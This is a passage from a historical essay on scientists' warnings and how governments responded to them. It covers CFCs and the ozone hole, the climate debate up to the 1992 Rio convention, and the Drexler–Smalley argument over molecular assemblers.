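The theory had hardly changed. The models combined the rates of more than a hundred reactions, and a new laboratory measurement of one or two of them could double or halve the predicted ozone loss. One of the reductions came from Rowland and Molina themselves, who reported in 1976 that chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which keeps some of the chlorine away from ozone.

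Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported the 1979 doubling alongside a British government study that described such figures as of doubtful significance. The next two reports supported the British doubts. By 1984 the Academy thought that total ozone might even increase for a time, because other gases people were adding to the air would offset the effect of CFCs. That year Harold Schiff, who had chaired the 1979 panel, published "Atmospheric chemistry: Ozone fears revisited" in *Nature*.

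These changes mattered because officials were weighing the cost of rules against the harm they would prevent. The Academy had estimated in 1982 that each 1% of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases of skin cancer, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). If cases rise in proportion, a 16.5% loss means roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and a 3% loss means 36,000 to 90,000. The lower range is still a lot of cancer, but the harm seemed distant and the estimate kept shrinking. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed to cap CFC production. The Reagan administration let the proposal lapse, DuPont wound down its search for substitutes, and world production, which had dipped after the aerosol ban, began to rise again.

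*Model Predictions*, a chapter in the 1985 international scientific assessment, still treated CFCs and related gases as the main threat to ozone. In March that year, governments signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer, but it committed them only to research and cooperation.

### The hole that no model predicted

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that about 40% of the ozone over their station disappeared each spring. They had at first held back the data because they suspected their instrument was faulty. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its processing software had flagged them as probable errors. When NASA's scientists checked those readings, they found that the thinning covered an area as large as the United States.

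Molina and Rowland's theory had led people to expect a gradual loss of ozone worldwide, greatest at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. Instead, the hole opened within weeks, only over Antarctica, and at less than half that altitude, where the reactions they had described should have had little effect. Their 1974 calculations had covered only reactions between gases, and they had said that almost nothing was known about what chlorine did on solid particles, where the missing reactions turned out to occur.

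In the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the pole. The air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere, which is normally too dry for them. Most of the chlorine there is held in two compounds that don't destroy ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the surface of the cloud particles these two react and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into single atoms in spring. Chlorine nitrate, which had lowered the estimates of ozone loss in 1976, therefore supplied some of the chlorine that caused the ozone hole.

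Another puzzle was how the original cycle could continue at that height, where the loose oxygen atoms needed for its fourth step are scarce. Molina and his wife, Luisa Molina, showed in the laboratory that two molecules of chlorine monoxide can join together instead. Sunlight then breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine.

Susan Solomon, an American atmospheric chemist, and her colleagues proposed in 1986 that a reaction on clouds led to the Antarctic ozone hole. Other scientists attributed it to changes in the winds or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, a NASA aircraft flew from Chile into the hole and measured chlorine monoxide and ozone. Ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose sharply, which the rival theories couldn't explain.

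### Montreal and London

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before the aircraft team announced its results. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Because nobody had yet proved what caused the hole, the negotiators officially based the treaty on the older theory of slow worldwide ozone loss. But they had all seen the satellite pictures, which probably had some influence.

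The manufacturers had also changed position by September 1986, when DuPont and the American trade association accepted international limits on CFCs. They had reason to fear a second American law that would restrict them but not their European competitors. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. This is some evidence that the prospect of regulation led to substitutes, and not only that substitutes led to regulation.

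The diplomats wrote a treaty that could still work if the forecasts were wrong. It required members to review the science regularly and let them tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who ran the UN Environment Programme, pushed hard for a deal when the European Community, which had large exporters, wanted only a cap on production.

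In March 1988 an international panel that included Rowland reported measurements showing that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, where most of the world's voters lived and most skin cancer cases occurred. DuPont responded within days by announcing that it would stop making CFCs. In 1989 fifteen producers sponsored a joint scientific review of the substitutes, some of which would not damage the ozone layer but would add to global warming. In London in June 1990 the treaty's members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries do so.

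Rowland and Molina's advocacy therefore mattered most in the 1970s, when there was little other evidence. By 1990 the measurements would have been convincing without it. Someone else would probably have connected CFCs to ozone loss within a few years of 1974, since Stolarski and Cicerone had already shown that chlorine could destroy ozone and Lovelock had detected CFCs in the atmosphere. But if nobody had, the British team would have found the hole in 1985 without a suspected cause, and governments would have spent years looking for one while CFC production grew.

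### The recovery

The World Meteorological Organization (1998) reported that ozone-destroying compounds in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994 and then began to fall. The treaty's Ozone Secretariat says that countries have now phased out 99.5% of the controlled substances.

The UN-backed 2022 assessment projected that, under existing policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats those dates, which the 2026 edition of the assessment is due to update. The hole still varies widely with the weather. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects recovery later this century.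 Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 peak.

The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that about 3.6% escapes and that use of these chemicals has more than doubled since 2000. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

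### Three answers

Congress, the press and the Academy heard Molina and Rowland within months. Lovelock's dismissal of their warning reached other scientists, but there is little sign that it changed any policy.

Governments first acted on the warning with the 1978 ban, which followed what Rowland had asked for and rested only on his and Molina's theory and the reviews that supported it. The agreements of 1987 and 1990 went further, and the people who measured the ozone and negotiated the treaty deserve at least as much credit for them as Rowland and Molina.

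Later evidence confirmed the central claim that CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone. Instruments eventually detected the predicted slow loss at about 40 kilometres as well. The long-range global forecasts can't be tested because governments cut emissions, but they completely missed the worst damage of the century, the Antarctic ozone hole. The hole had already formed by 1984, when the best available estimate of global ozone loss was the lowest yet.

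## Climate: eminent scientists on both sides, 1896–1992

Governments agreed to phase out CFCs sixteen years after two chemists first warned about them. A treaty on global warming took far longer. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide (CO₂) from burning coal could warm the Earth, but countries did not sign a climate treaty until 1992, and it did not oblige any of them to burn less coal. Coal and oil were much harder to replace than CFCs, and eminent scientists gave governments conflicting advice. Some of those who favoured waiting had helped to establish that there was a problem.

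### The founder who welcomed warming

Arrhenius, a founder of physical chemistry who won a Nobel Prize in 1903, was trying to explain the ice ages. CO₂ lets sunlight through but absorbs part of the heat the ground radiates towards space. He estimated this absorption from measurements of the Moon's radiation, then calculated by hand how the temperature at each latitude would change with the amount of CO₂. He found that doubling the CO₂ would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C, and later reduced this to about 4 °C. He also noticed that each doubling adds roughly the same warming, which is why scientists still express the effect in degrees per doubling.

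At first Arrhenius expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to take thousands of years to double. By 1908 he thought it might take only centuries. He looked forward to the change because he expected it to bring milder weather to cold countries and larger harvests. But he had calculated its effect on temperatures, not on harvests or sea levels, so his authority as a chemist did not extend to his opinion that it would be good.

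Most physicists soon dismissed the warming effect of added CO₂, believing that water vapour and the CO₂ already in the air absorbed all the heat they could. Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, revived the idea in 1938 with weather records showing that the world had warmed. He welcomed the warming because he thought it might hold off the next ice age.

In 1957, Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, and the chemist Hans Suess made the question more urgent by showing that the chemistry of seawater limits how much of the extra CO₂ the oceans can absorb. Many scientists had assumed that the oceans would absorb nearly all of it. Revelle and Suess wrote that humanity was carrying out a "large scale geophysical experiment", a phrase that expressed as much curiosity as worry, though it now sounds like an alarm. Revelle also hired Charles Keeling, whose instruments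 recorded CO₂ rising from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979.

In 1965 Revelle led the climate experts on a panel advising President Lyndon Johnson. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* quotes their warning of "marked changes in climate" that no single country could control. The only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the sea. In 1977, after Revelle chaired another panel, the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations* went further, saying it might be necessary to "reverse the trend" in burning fossil fuels if research confirmed the danger.

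### Five days at Woods Hole

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter proposed an $88 billion programme to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more CO₂ than ordinary oil. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald objected in the *Washington Post*, and a senator asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The Academy turned to Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of computer weather forecasting. He and eight colleagues met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, from 23 to 27 July.

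They took on one question. If CO₂ increased on a known schedule, how well could anyone predict what the climate would do? Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, began with physics simple enough to check by hand. The warming, ΔT, equals the extra heating, ΔQ, divided by λ, the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree it warms:

1. Doubled CO₂ adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. Laboratory measurements supported this figure, which the group trusted to within 25%.
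2. If nothing but the temperature changed, the Earth would shed about 4 more watts per square metre for each degree, so it would warm by 1 °C.
3. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. This cuts λ to about 2 and doubles the warming to 2 °C.
4. Melting snow and ice uncover darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. With λ now at about 1.7, the warming comes to 2.4 °C.

The group thought λ could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction, which gave a range of 1.6 to 4.5 °C. The range extends further upwards than downwards because λ is in the denominator, so subtracting 0.8 changes the answer much more than adding 0.8.

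Charney's group relied more on five computer simulations of the whole atmosphere, three by Syukuro Manabe's group at Princeton and two by James Hansen's at NASA. They judged that Manabe's models underestimated the warming from clouds and melting ice, and that Hansen's overestimated it. They therefore took Manabe's lowest result, 2 °C, as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from Hansen's more realistic run as an upper bound. They then lowered the lower bound by half a degree and raised the upper one by a full degree, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C most likely. They called the bounds "at best informed guesses".

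The guesses were close to later estimates. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews this research, also gave a best estimate of 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. In *The Charney Report*, Nicholls (2019) calls the report the first comprehensive assessment of climate change due to CO₂. "Comprehensive" somewhat overstates the scope of a five-day meeting about one question, but the narrow focus probably helped the group estimate well. The group declined to forecast how much fuel people would burn, saying they weren't competent to do so.

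Specialist knowledge mattered even in the first step, estimating the extra heating. JASON, a group of eminent physicists who mainly advised on defence, had made its own estimate, which Charney's group found to be one and a half to two times too large.

Charney and his colleagues also thought the oceans could absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. They worried that people might then see no clear sign of it until a large change was already unavoidable. Verner Suomi, whose board had convened the group, wrote in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

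### The committee that advised waiting

Congress passed Carter's fuel programme in 1980 and ordered a fuller study from the Academy. The study's chairman, William Nierenberg, was a nuclear physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, succeeded Revelle at Scripps, and belonged to JASON. His committee included Revelle, the climate modeller Joseph Smagorinsky, and the economists Thomas Schelling and William Nordhaus.

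Their report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983. The committee kept Charney's range but considered the lower half more probable. Nordhaus expected CO₂ to reach double its earlier level around 2070, later than most previous forecasts, and Revelle expected the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century. The committee advised more research and no immediate move away from fossil fuels. Nierenberg summed up its attitude as "concern, but not panic", though the summary also warned that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined".

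In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused Nierenberg of using the summary to play down what the committee's scientists believed. They argued that a consensus for action was emerging by 1980, that the scientists' chapters conflicted with the economists', and that Nierenberg sided with the economists. According to a LitCharts guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, which Oreskes and Conway later wrote, scientists wrote five chapters on the likelihood and effects of climate change, and economists who disagreed wrote two. Schelling, for instance, preferred treating the symptoms of warming to addressing its causes, because nobody could know how people would live in the future.

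The historians also cited a complaint from a reviewer, Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who wrote of "trans-scientific" questions. He said the draft gave an impression of "let's cool it".

Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010), in *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, replied point by point. They are Nierenberg's son, son-in-law and daughter, so they had an obvious interest, but they worked from the committee's own papers. Their main answers were:

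- Congress, not Nierenberg, had asked for a study of economic and social effects.
- A staff scientist, Jesse Ausubel, drafted the summary, and every member endorsed it.
- The preference for the lower half of Charney's range came from a panel of scientists, not from Nierenberg.
- Of more than 20 reviewers, only two objected to the overall tone. Weinberg wanted a stronger statement in favour of nuclear power, and the other thought the draft should have done more to calm people down.
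- Revelle himself was not alarmed. In 1982 he told colleagues that more CO₂ would probably help farms that depend on rain.

They also compared *Changing Climate* with a report the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued two days earlier. The EPA predicted more than 5 °C of warming by 2100 but recommended no cuts either. It considered a ban on coal and shale oil starting in 2000 politically impossible and calculated that such a ban would only reduce the warming to 3.5 °C.

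Nierenberg's family makes the stronger case about what happened inside the committee. Scientists as eminent as Revelle could have dissented and did not, although signing doesn't prove that they would have chosen the same emphasis. The Reagan administration then used the committee's report to dismiss the EPA's. That shows the advice was convenient for the administration, but not that Nierenberg had distorted it.

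In 1980 Schelling, Revelle, Nierenberg and two others wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." They were wrong about the central number, the warming expected from doubled CO₂. The IPCC raised the bottom of its likely range for that warming to 2 °C in 2007, but in 2013 it went back to 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range as in 1979. It narrowed the range again in 2021, by which time CO₂ had passed 410 parts per million. Waiting made sense only if the uncertainty would shrink before the warming delayed by the oceans arrived, and Charney's group had given reasons to doubt that.

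The panel's preference for low estimates of warming didn't last either. The panel had compared the temperature record with the rise in CO₂ and inferred that the climate was not very sensitive, provided that nothing else had affected the temperature. But smoke and sulphate particles from the same chimneys as the CO₂ had been reflecting sunlight and hiding part of the warming.

### Hansen's testimony

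By 1988 James Hansen, one of the founders of climate modelling, was running NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. His testimony to Congress in 1987 had attracted little coverage. He testified again on 23 June 1988, to a Senate committee, during a severe drought. *Senate Hearing of James E. Hansen (1988)* reports that Senator Timothy Wirth, who organised the hearing, later said he had scheduled it for a time of year when Washington was usually very hot.

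In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) claimed that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that he could attribute the warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to make heatwaves more likely. He projected that in Washington, 55 to 70% of summers in the 1990s would be as hot as the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980. He added that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect.

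Hansen's "99 percent" was a narrower claim than most people remember. He calculated that natural variation alone had about a 1% chance of producing so much warming, and concluded with 99% confidence that the trend was real. Strictly, that doesn't follow, because the 1% was the chance of seeing so much warming if there were no trend, not the chance that there was no trend. An Associated Press report in the Press Herald then applied the figure to the cause, saying Hansen gave only a 1% chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases. Twenty years later, Craig (2008) described him as 99% certain that pollution was also already causing droughts and heatwaves, which was close to the opposite of what he had told the senators about droughts.

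Other climate scientists complained that Hansen had claimed too much too soon, and in 1990 the IPCC still thought that an unequivocal detection might be a decade or more away. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) used better estimates of natural variation and found that temperatures had been outside the natural range since about 1978. RealClimate is a blog by climate scientists, and one of its founders, Gavin Schmidt, later ran Hansen's institute, so it is a sympathetic source. But even after doubling the estimate of natural variation, it found every year after 1985 more than three standard deviations too warm.

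Hansen also showed forecasts for three scenarios. The trends below come from a January 2026 update by RealClimate and start in 1984:

| Scenario | Greenhouse gases | Warming per decade |
|---|---|---|
| A, "business as usual" | Growth keeps accelerating | 0.35 °C |
| B | Growth continues more slowly | 0.29 °C |
| C, "draconian emission cuts" | Net growth ends by 2000 | 0.15 °C |
| Observed | | 0.23 °C |

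The world therefore warmed less than in scenario B and much more than in scenario C. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Hausfather Climate Model Paper Not What It's Cracked up to Be* concludes that Hansen's model substantially exaggerated the warming, and correctly stresses that Hansen himself had called scenario A business as usual. It is fair to hold him to that label, but he used scenario B for the maps he showed the senators. Each forecast also combined a guess about future greenhouse gases with a calculation of their effect.

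Most of the error came from Hansen's guess about future greenhouse gases. RealClimate calculated in 2018 that the gases in scenario A had nearly twice the heating effect of the real ones, and that the effect in scenario B was 20 to 30% too high. Almost all of the excess in B came from CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol had since restricted. Scaling B down to match the real gases gave warming of 0.20 to 0.22 °C per decade, compared with a measured 0.19 to 0.21 °C. Hansen's model was also somewhat too sensitive. It gave 4.2 °C of warming for doubled CO₂, and about 3.6 °C would have fitted better.

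Newspapers and broadcasters had been covering the extreme weather for months and immediately began to discuss it alongside the greenhouse effect. Craig reports that within weeks members of Congress had sponsored several bills to regulate CO₂ and that George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to mobilise other countries. None of the bills led to a limit on emissions.

Hansen had told Congress much the same thing in 1987, so the heat and drought probably explain a good deal of the difference. But reporters still needed someone of his standing to link the weather to global warming, even though he did so more carefully than they did.

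### Three physicists and the White House

Nierenberg, Frederick Seitz and Robert Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 as a small think tank that defended President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Seitz had helped found solid-state physics and had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Jastrow, an astrophysicist, had set up the NASA institute that Hansen now ran.

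In 1989 Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz published a short report on global warming. They pointed out that much of the century's warming came before 1940, when CO₂ was rising slowly, and that temperatures then dipped while CO₂ rose faster. They concluded that the Sun better explained this pattern, and predicted that the Sun would weaken in the next century and offset much of any greenhouse warming.

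The White House invited Nierenberg to present these conclusions, as Oreskes and Conway recount in *Merchants of Doubt*. The three men had advised governments for decades and knew how to write for officials. John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, was also a receptive reader, an engineer who distrusted climate models and opposed costly limits on energy. The institute could reach the president's staff without first persuading climate scientists, just as Einstein's letter had reached Roosevelt before rival physicists could comment on it.

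The puzzle about the years around 1940 was real, but the solar explanation had two serious weaknesses. First, Hansen had already told the Senate that the stratosphere seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed. Greenhouse gases produce that pattern, whereas a brighter Sun should warm both. Second, by Charney's equation, if small changes in the Sun had caused large changes in temperature, λ must be small, and a small λ means that CO₂ would also cause strong warming. The Marshall Institute's explanation therefore required a climate that was sensitive to the Sun but not to CO₂. Satellites have since found no upward trend in the Sun's output that could explain the warming, and the predicted cooling has not occurred.

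The charge of epistemic trespassing is strongest against Seitz, who had done no significant work on climate. It is weaker against Nierenberg, who had run an institution that studied climate and had chaired a major assessment. But all three men presented a minority view to officials who could not easily tell a famous physicist from a climate specialist and who had reasons to prefer that view.

Richard Lindzen, an MIT meteorologist whom Charney's group had consulted, made a better scientific case for doubt. He argued around 1990 that warming would make tropical storm clouds dry out the upper air, which would weaken or reverse the water-vapour effect in Charney's third step. This claim was specific, testable and within his own field. When the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth in 1991–92, the upper air lost moisture about as the standard models predicted, which was evidence against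 his argument.

### Revelle's last article

Both sides drew on Revelle's reputation. In 1991 a small Washington journal, *Cosmos*, published an article under the names of S. Fred Singer, Revelle and Chauncey Starr, which called the science too uncertain to justify "drastic action at this time". Singer was a physicist sceptical of environmental regulation, and Starr an engineer who had led research for the electricity industry. Revelle died that July. In 1992 Al Gore, who had taken Revelle's course at Harvard in the 1960s, credited him in *Earth in the Balance*, a book calling for urgent action.

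During the 1992 election campaign, journalists used the article to argue that Gore's mentor, Revelle, disagreed with him. James Stockdale, an independent candidate for vice president, raised it in the televised debate that October. Gore replied that people had taken Revelle's words out of context.

Justin Lancaster, who had worked with Revelle at the end of his life, said that Singer had pressured Revelle into lending his name when he was old and sick. Revelle had a heart attack in early 1990 and was slow to return the draft. The proofs predicted less than 1 °C of warming in the next century. Someone had written "one to three degrees" in the margin beside that prediction, and Lancaster identified the handwriting as Revelle's. The published version gave no figure and called the likely warming modest. Singer sued Lancaster for libel. Lancaster retracted his accusations in a 1994 settlement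 but withdrew the retraction years later.

Singer maintained that Revelle had been a willing co-author. He could cite letters from July 1988, weeks after Hansen's testimony, in which Revelle advised members of Congress to wait another ten or twenty years before being convinced and not to cause too much alarm. The letters were consistent with Revelle's lack of alarm on the 1983 committee. Revelle's daughter Carolyn replied in the *Washington Post* that he had objected only to drastic measures and had favoured many cheaper ones, such as saving energy and planting trees.

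The letters make it hard to believe that Singer invented all of the article's caution, but the correction on the proofs makes it unlikely that Revelle agreed with all of it. The dispute gave neither Gore nor his critics much evidence about the climate, because Revelle's opinion was only as strong as his reasons for it, and those had been in print for years.

### A treaty without limits

The IPCC first met in November 1988, five months after Hansen's testimony, but two United Nations agencies were already planning it in 1987. Scientists at a 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, had urged governments to start considering a treaty. American officials supported the panel partly because they wanted governments, not just independent scientists, to control the assessments. Its first chairman was Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who had been in Charney's group. Bolin's influence was less visible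 than Hansen's, but he probably did more to shape what governments read.

At a meeting of ministers in the Netherlands in 1989, the United States helped block an agreement to freeze emissions by 2000. That year the White House budget office altered Hansen's written testimony to make his conclusions sound less certain, and he told the Senate so. At Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, more than 150 countries signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change. They agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, to report their emissions and to keep meeting. Industrial countries were to aim for a return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, but Bush had refused a binding target.

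The main founders were all heard, Charney by officials, Revelle by presidents and Hansen by the public at large. Governments did not act on the scientists' calls for binding cuts, but they did act on requests for research, regular assessment and negotiation, and the careers of Revelle and Bolin show how founders contributed to these efforts. The Marshall Institute's founders got the delay they recommended, though they probably did not cause much of it. Carter had pushed for more coal five years before the institute existed, and Sununu would have objected to the cost of cuts even without the institute's help.

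Later evidence has confirmed Charney's range and Hansen's claim that the warming had begun, though Hansen's main forecasts were somewhat too high. Arrhenius was right that CO₂ would warm the Earth, but warming has not brought the general benefit he expected, although some cold regions have gained longer growing seasons. Nierenberg's committee forecast the growth of CO₂ fairly well but tended to underestimate the warming, and the Marshall Institute was wrong about a cooling Sun.

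## Nanotechnology: Drexler's warning and Smalley's rebuttal, 1986–2004

Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued about a machine that nobody had built, so they had no equivalent of the carbon dioxide measurements available to scientists who argued about global warming. Drexler warned that the machine might destroy life on Earth, and Smalley replied that it could never exist. Each had some claim to have founded nanotechnology, the study and manipulation of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre.

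### A machine that builds with molecules

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines could build smaller machines, which could build still smaller ones, until they were arranging atoms. A Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining. In 1986 Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, made the word famous with a popular book.

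Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, started from the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads genetic instructions and joins small molecules in the right order to make a protein. He thought engineers could get from there to a general-purpose "assembler" in four steps:

1. They learn to design new proteins that work as simple machines.
2. They use these to build machines from tougher materials, since protein stops working when it dries out and cooks when it gets hot.
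3. A computer directs one of the tougher machines to hold an object steady and press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot until a bond forms.
4. The machine repeats this, adding a few atoms at a time. It can build almost anything chemically stable, including another assembler.

Drexler expected all this within ten to fifty years. Because the assembler could copy itself, it would be cheap but also dangerous. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one assembler would become more than 68 billion after ten hours and 36 doublings. In under two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first. Drexler imagined tough artificial bacteria that outcompeted real ones and could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo.

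Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, so he wanted the United States and its allies to develop it first and prepare defences, rather than asking anyone to stop. He co-founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, to encourage this. In 1992 he explained his ideas to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. According to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, some people who heard about assemblers called Drexler crazy, but Gore seemed to know the subject well.

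### Joy's essay and the new federal programme

On 21 January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Lane and Kalil, two of its advocates in the White House, recall that his budget proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale research from $270 million to $495 million. In March, before Congress had approved the money, Wired (2000) published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems.

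Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Worse, he thought, the products of these technologies might copy themselves. He had enjoyed *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, until physicists persuaded him that assemblers wouldn't work any time soon. In the summer of 1999 one of them told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy reread the book, was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers, and decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. This was a large leap, because a molecular circuit doesn't build anything, let alone copy itself.

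His remedy was much more drastic than Drexler's. Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, quotes him as wanting to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy was a founder in computing who had helped create widely used versions of the Unix operating system, but he had no such standing in chemistry. The press still covered his essay. Markoff (2000) reported it on the day it went on sale and called Joy an "unlikely prophet". By May he was speaking at the headquarters of the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies funding the new initiative. *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (Jackson, 2000) quotes him as saying, "I won't work on nanotechnology." This was a small sacrifice, since he designed software and computer chips.

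Officials and companies had reason to worry about public opinion. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) describes how often people in the field brought up nuclear power and genetically modified crops, two technologies that lost a great deal of money after the public turned against them. In 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about swarms of tiny predatory robots, brought Joy's fears to a wider audience. Federal spending on nanotechnology still rose, from $270 million in 2000 to $422 million in 2001 and $960 million in 2004.

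Few people had checked whether grey goo was physically plausible. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Robert Freitas, who worked on designs for medical nanorobots, made what he called a first attempt to do so with numbers. Machines that tear molecules apart and rebuild them give off more heat the faster they work. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere, far longer than "a matter of days". Faster ones would be easier to detect. He still thought the danger real enough to justify monitoring.

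### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering carbon-60, a hollow molecule shaped like a football. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which Scientific American published in September 2001, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never". His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. A chemical reaction takes place in a region about a nanometre across, and the outcome depends on every atom nearby.
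2. To control the reaction, an assembler must control all those atoms, and so it needs an arm for each.
3. The arms consist of atoms too, so they won't all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.
4. An atom that the machine picks up will also bond to the arm, which often won't be able to release it in the right place. This was the "sticky fingers" problem.

The third step is sound. A cubic nanometre of diamond contains only about 176 atoms, so even a few arms three or four atoms thick would fill the space. The second step is the weak one. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains their exchange, including an open letter of April 2003 in which Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place, so a machine needs only to position the molecule. Enzymes, the proteins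 that speed up reactions in cells, do precise chemistry without controlling each atom.

Drexler's side also answered Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes how Ralph Merkle and a colleague used standard quantum chemistry to calculate how a tool might leave one carbon atom on a diamond surface. The tool pushes the atom into place, and the atom bonds more strongly to the surface than to the tool. The tool then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one of its two remaining bonds to the atom, and pulls away to break the other.

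Experiments also counted against any general claim that a tool cannot release an atom it has picked up. In 1999 chemists at Cornell University used the tip of a microscope to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom and bond the two. In 2003 a Japanese team used a tip to pull single atoms out of a silicon surface and put atoms back. Both teams worked slowly, on very cold surfaces in a vacuum, and neither apparatus resembled an assembler.

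Drexler accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, which was only partly fair. *Engines of Creation* did describe enzyme-like tools, but it also promised machines that would place atoms "in almost any reasonable arrangement", and in its foreword the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote of stacking atoms. A reader could easily picture tiny hands, and Smalley mostly rebutted this popular version. Drexler's technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), grew out of his MIT doctorate and described something more limited, a desktop factory in which fixed machinery passes molecular parts along conveyors. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* notes that Drexler considered his analysis of the 1986 idea less certain than his analysis of the factory.

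### The argument about water

In his reply Smalley accepted that a machine with something like an enzyme at its tip could do precise chemistry. But enzymes work in water, he wrote, so the machine could make only what is stable in water. Living things can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. If Drexler had in mind a kind of enzyme that worked without water, its chemistry was a vast area that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to explain it.

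Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute pointed out that two chemists had shown in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents with almost no water, and that a few can act on vapours. But these enzymes usually keep a thin layer of water on their surface, and working in a solvent doesn't enable them to make steel, so the discovery didn't show that Drexler's factory was possible.

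Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. Pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, he wrote, but seldom the one you want, because the atoms have to move along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few of their movements. Drexler had said that engineers could choose different molecules, or a different product, whenever a reaction went wrong. Smalley suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

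Neither man could establish how long the list was. Merkle's calculation suggested that it had at least one entry, and a factory that makes computers would need many. Drexler said his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny, but few chemists had tried hard to refute it and hardly anyone had tried to test it in a laboratory. He compared his work to physicists' calculations about chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. However, the physicists could measure how many neutrons a splitting nucleus released, and Drexler had no comparable measurement.

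Smalley ended by changing the subject to children's fears. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read 30 of their essays on nanotechnology. Nearly half the writers took self-copying robots for granted, and most were deeply worried.

### Whose field was it?

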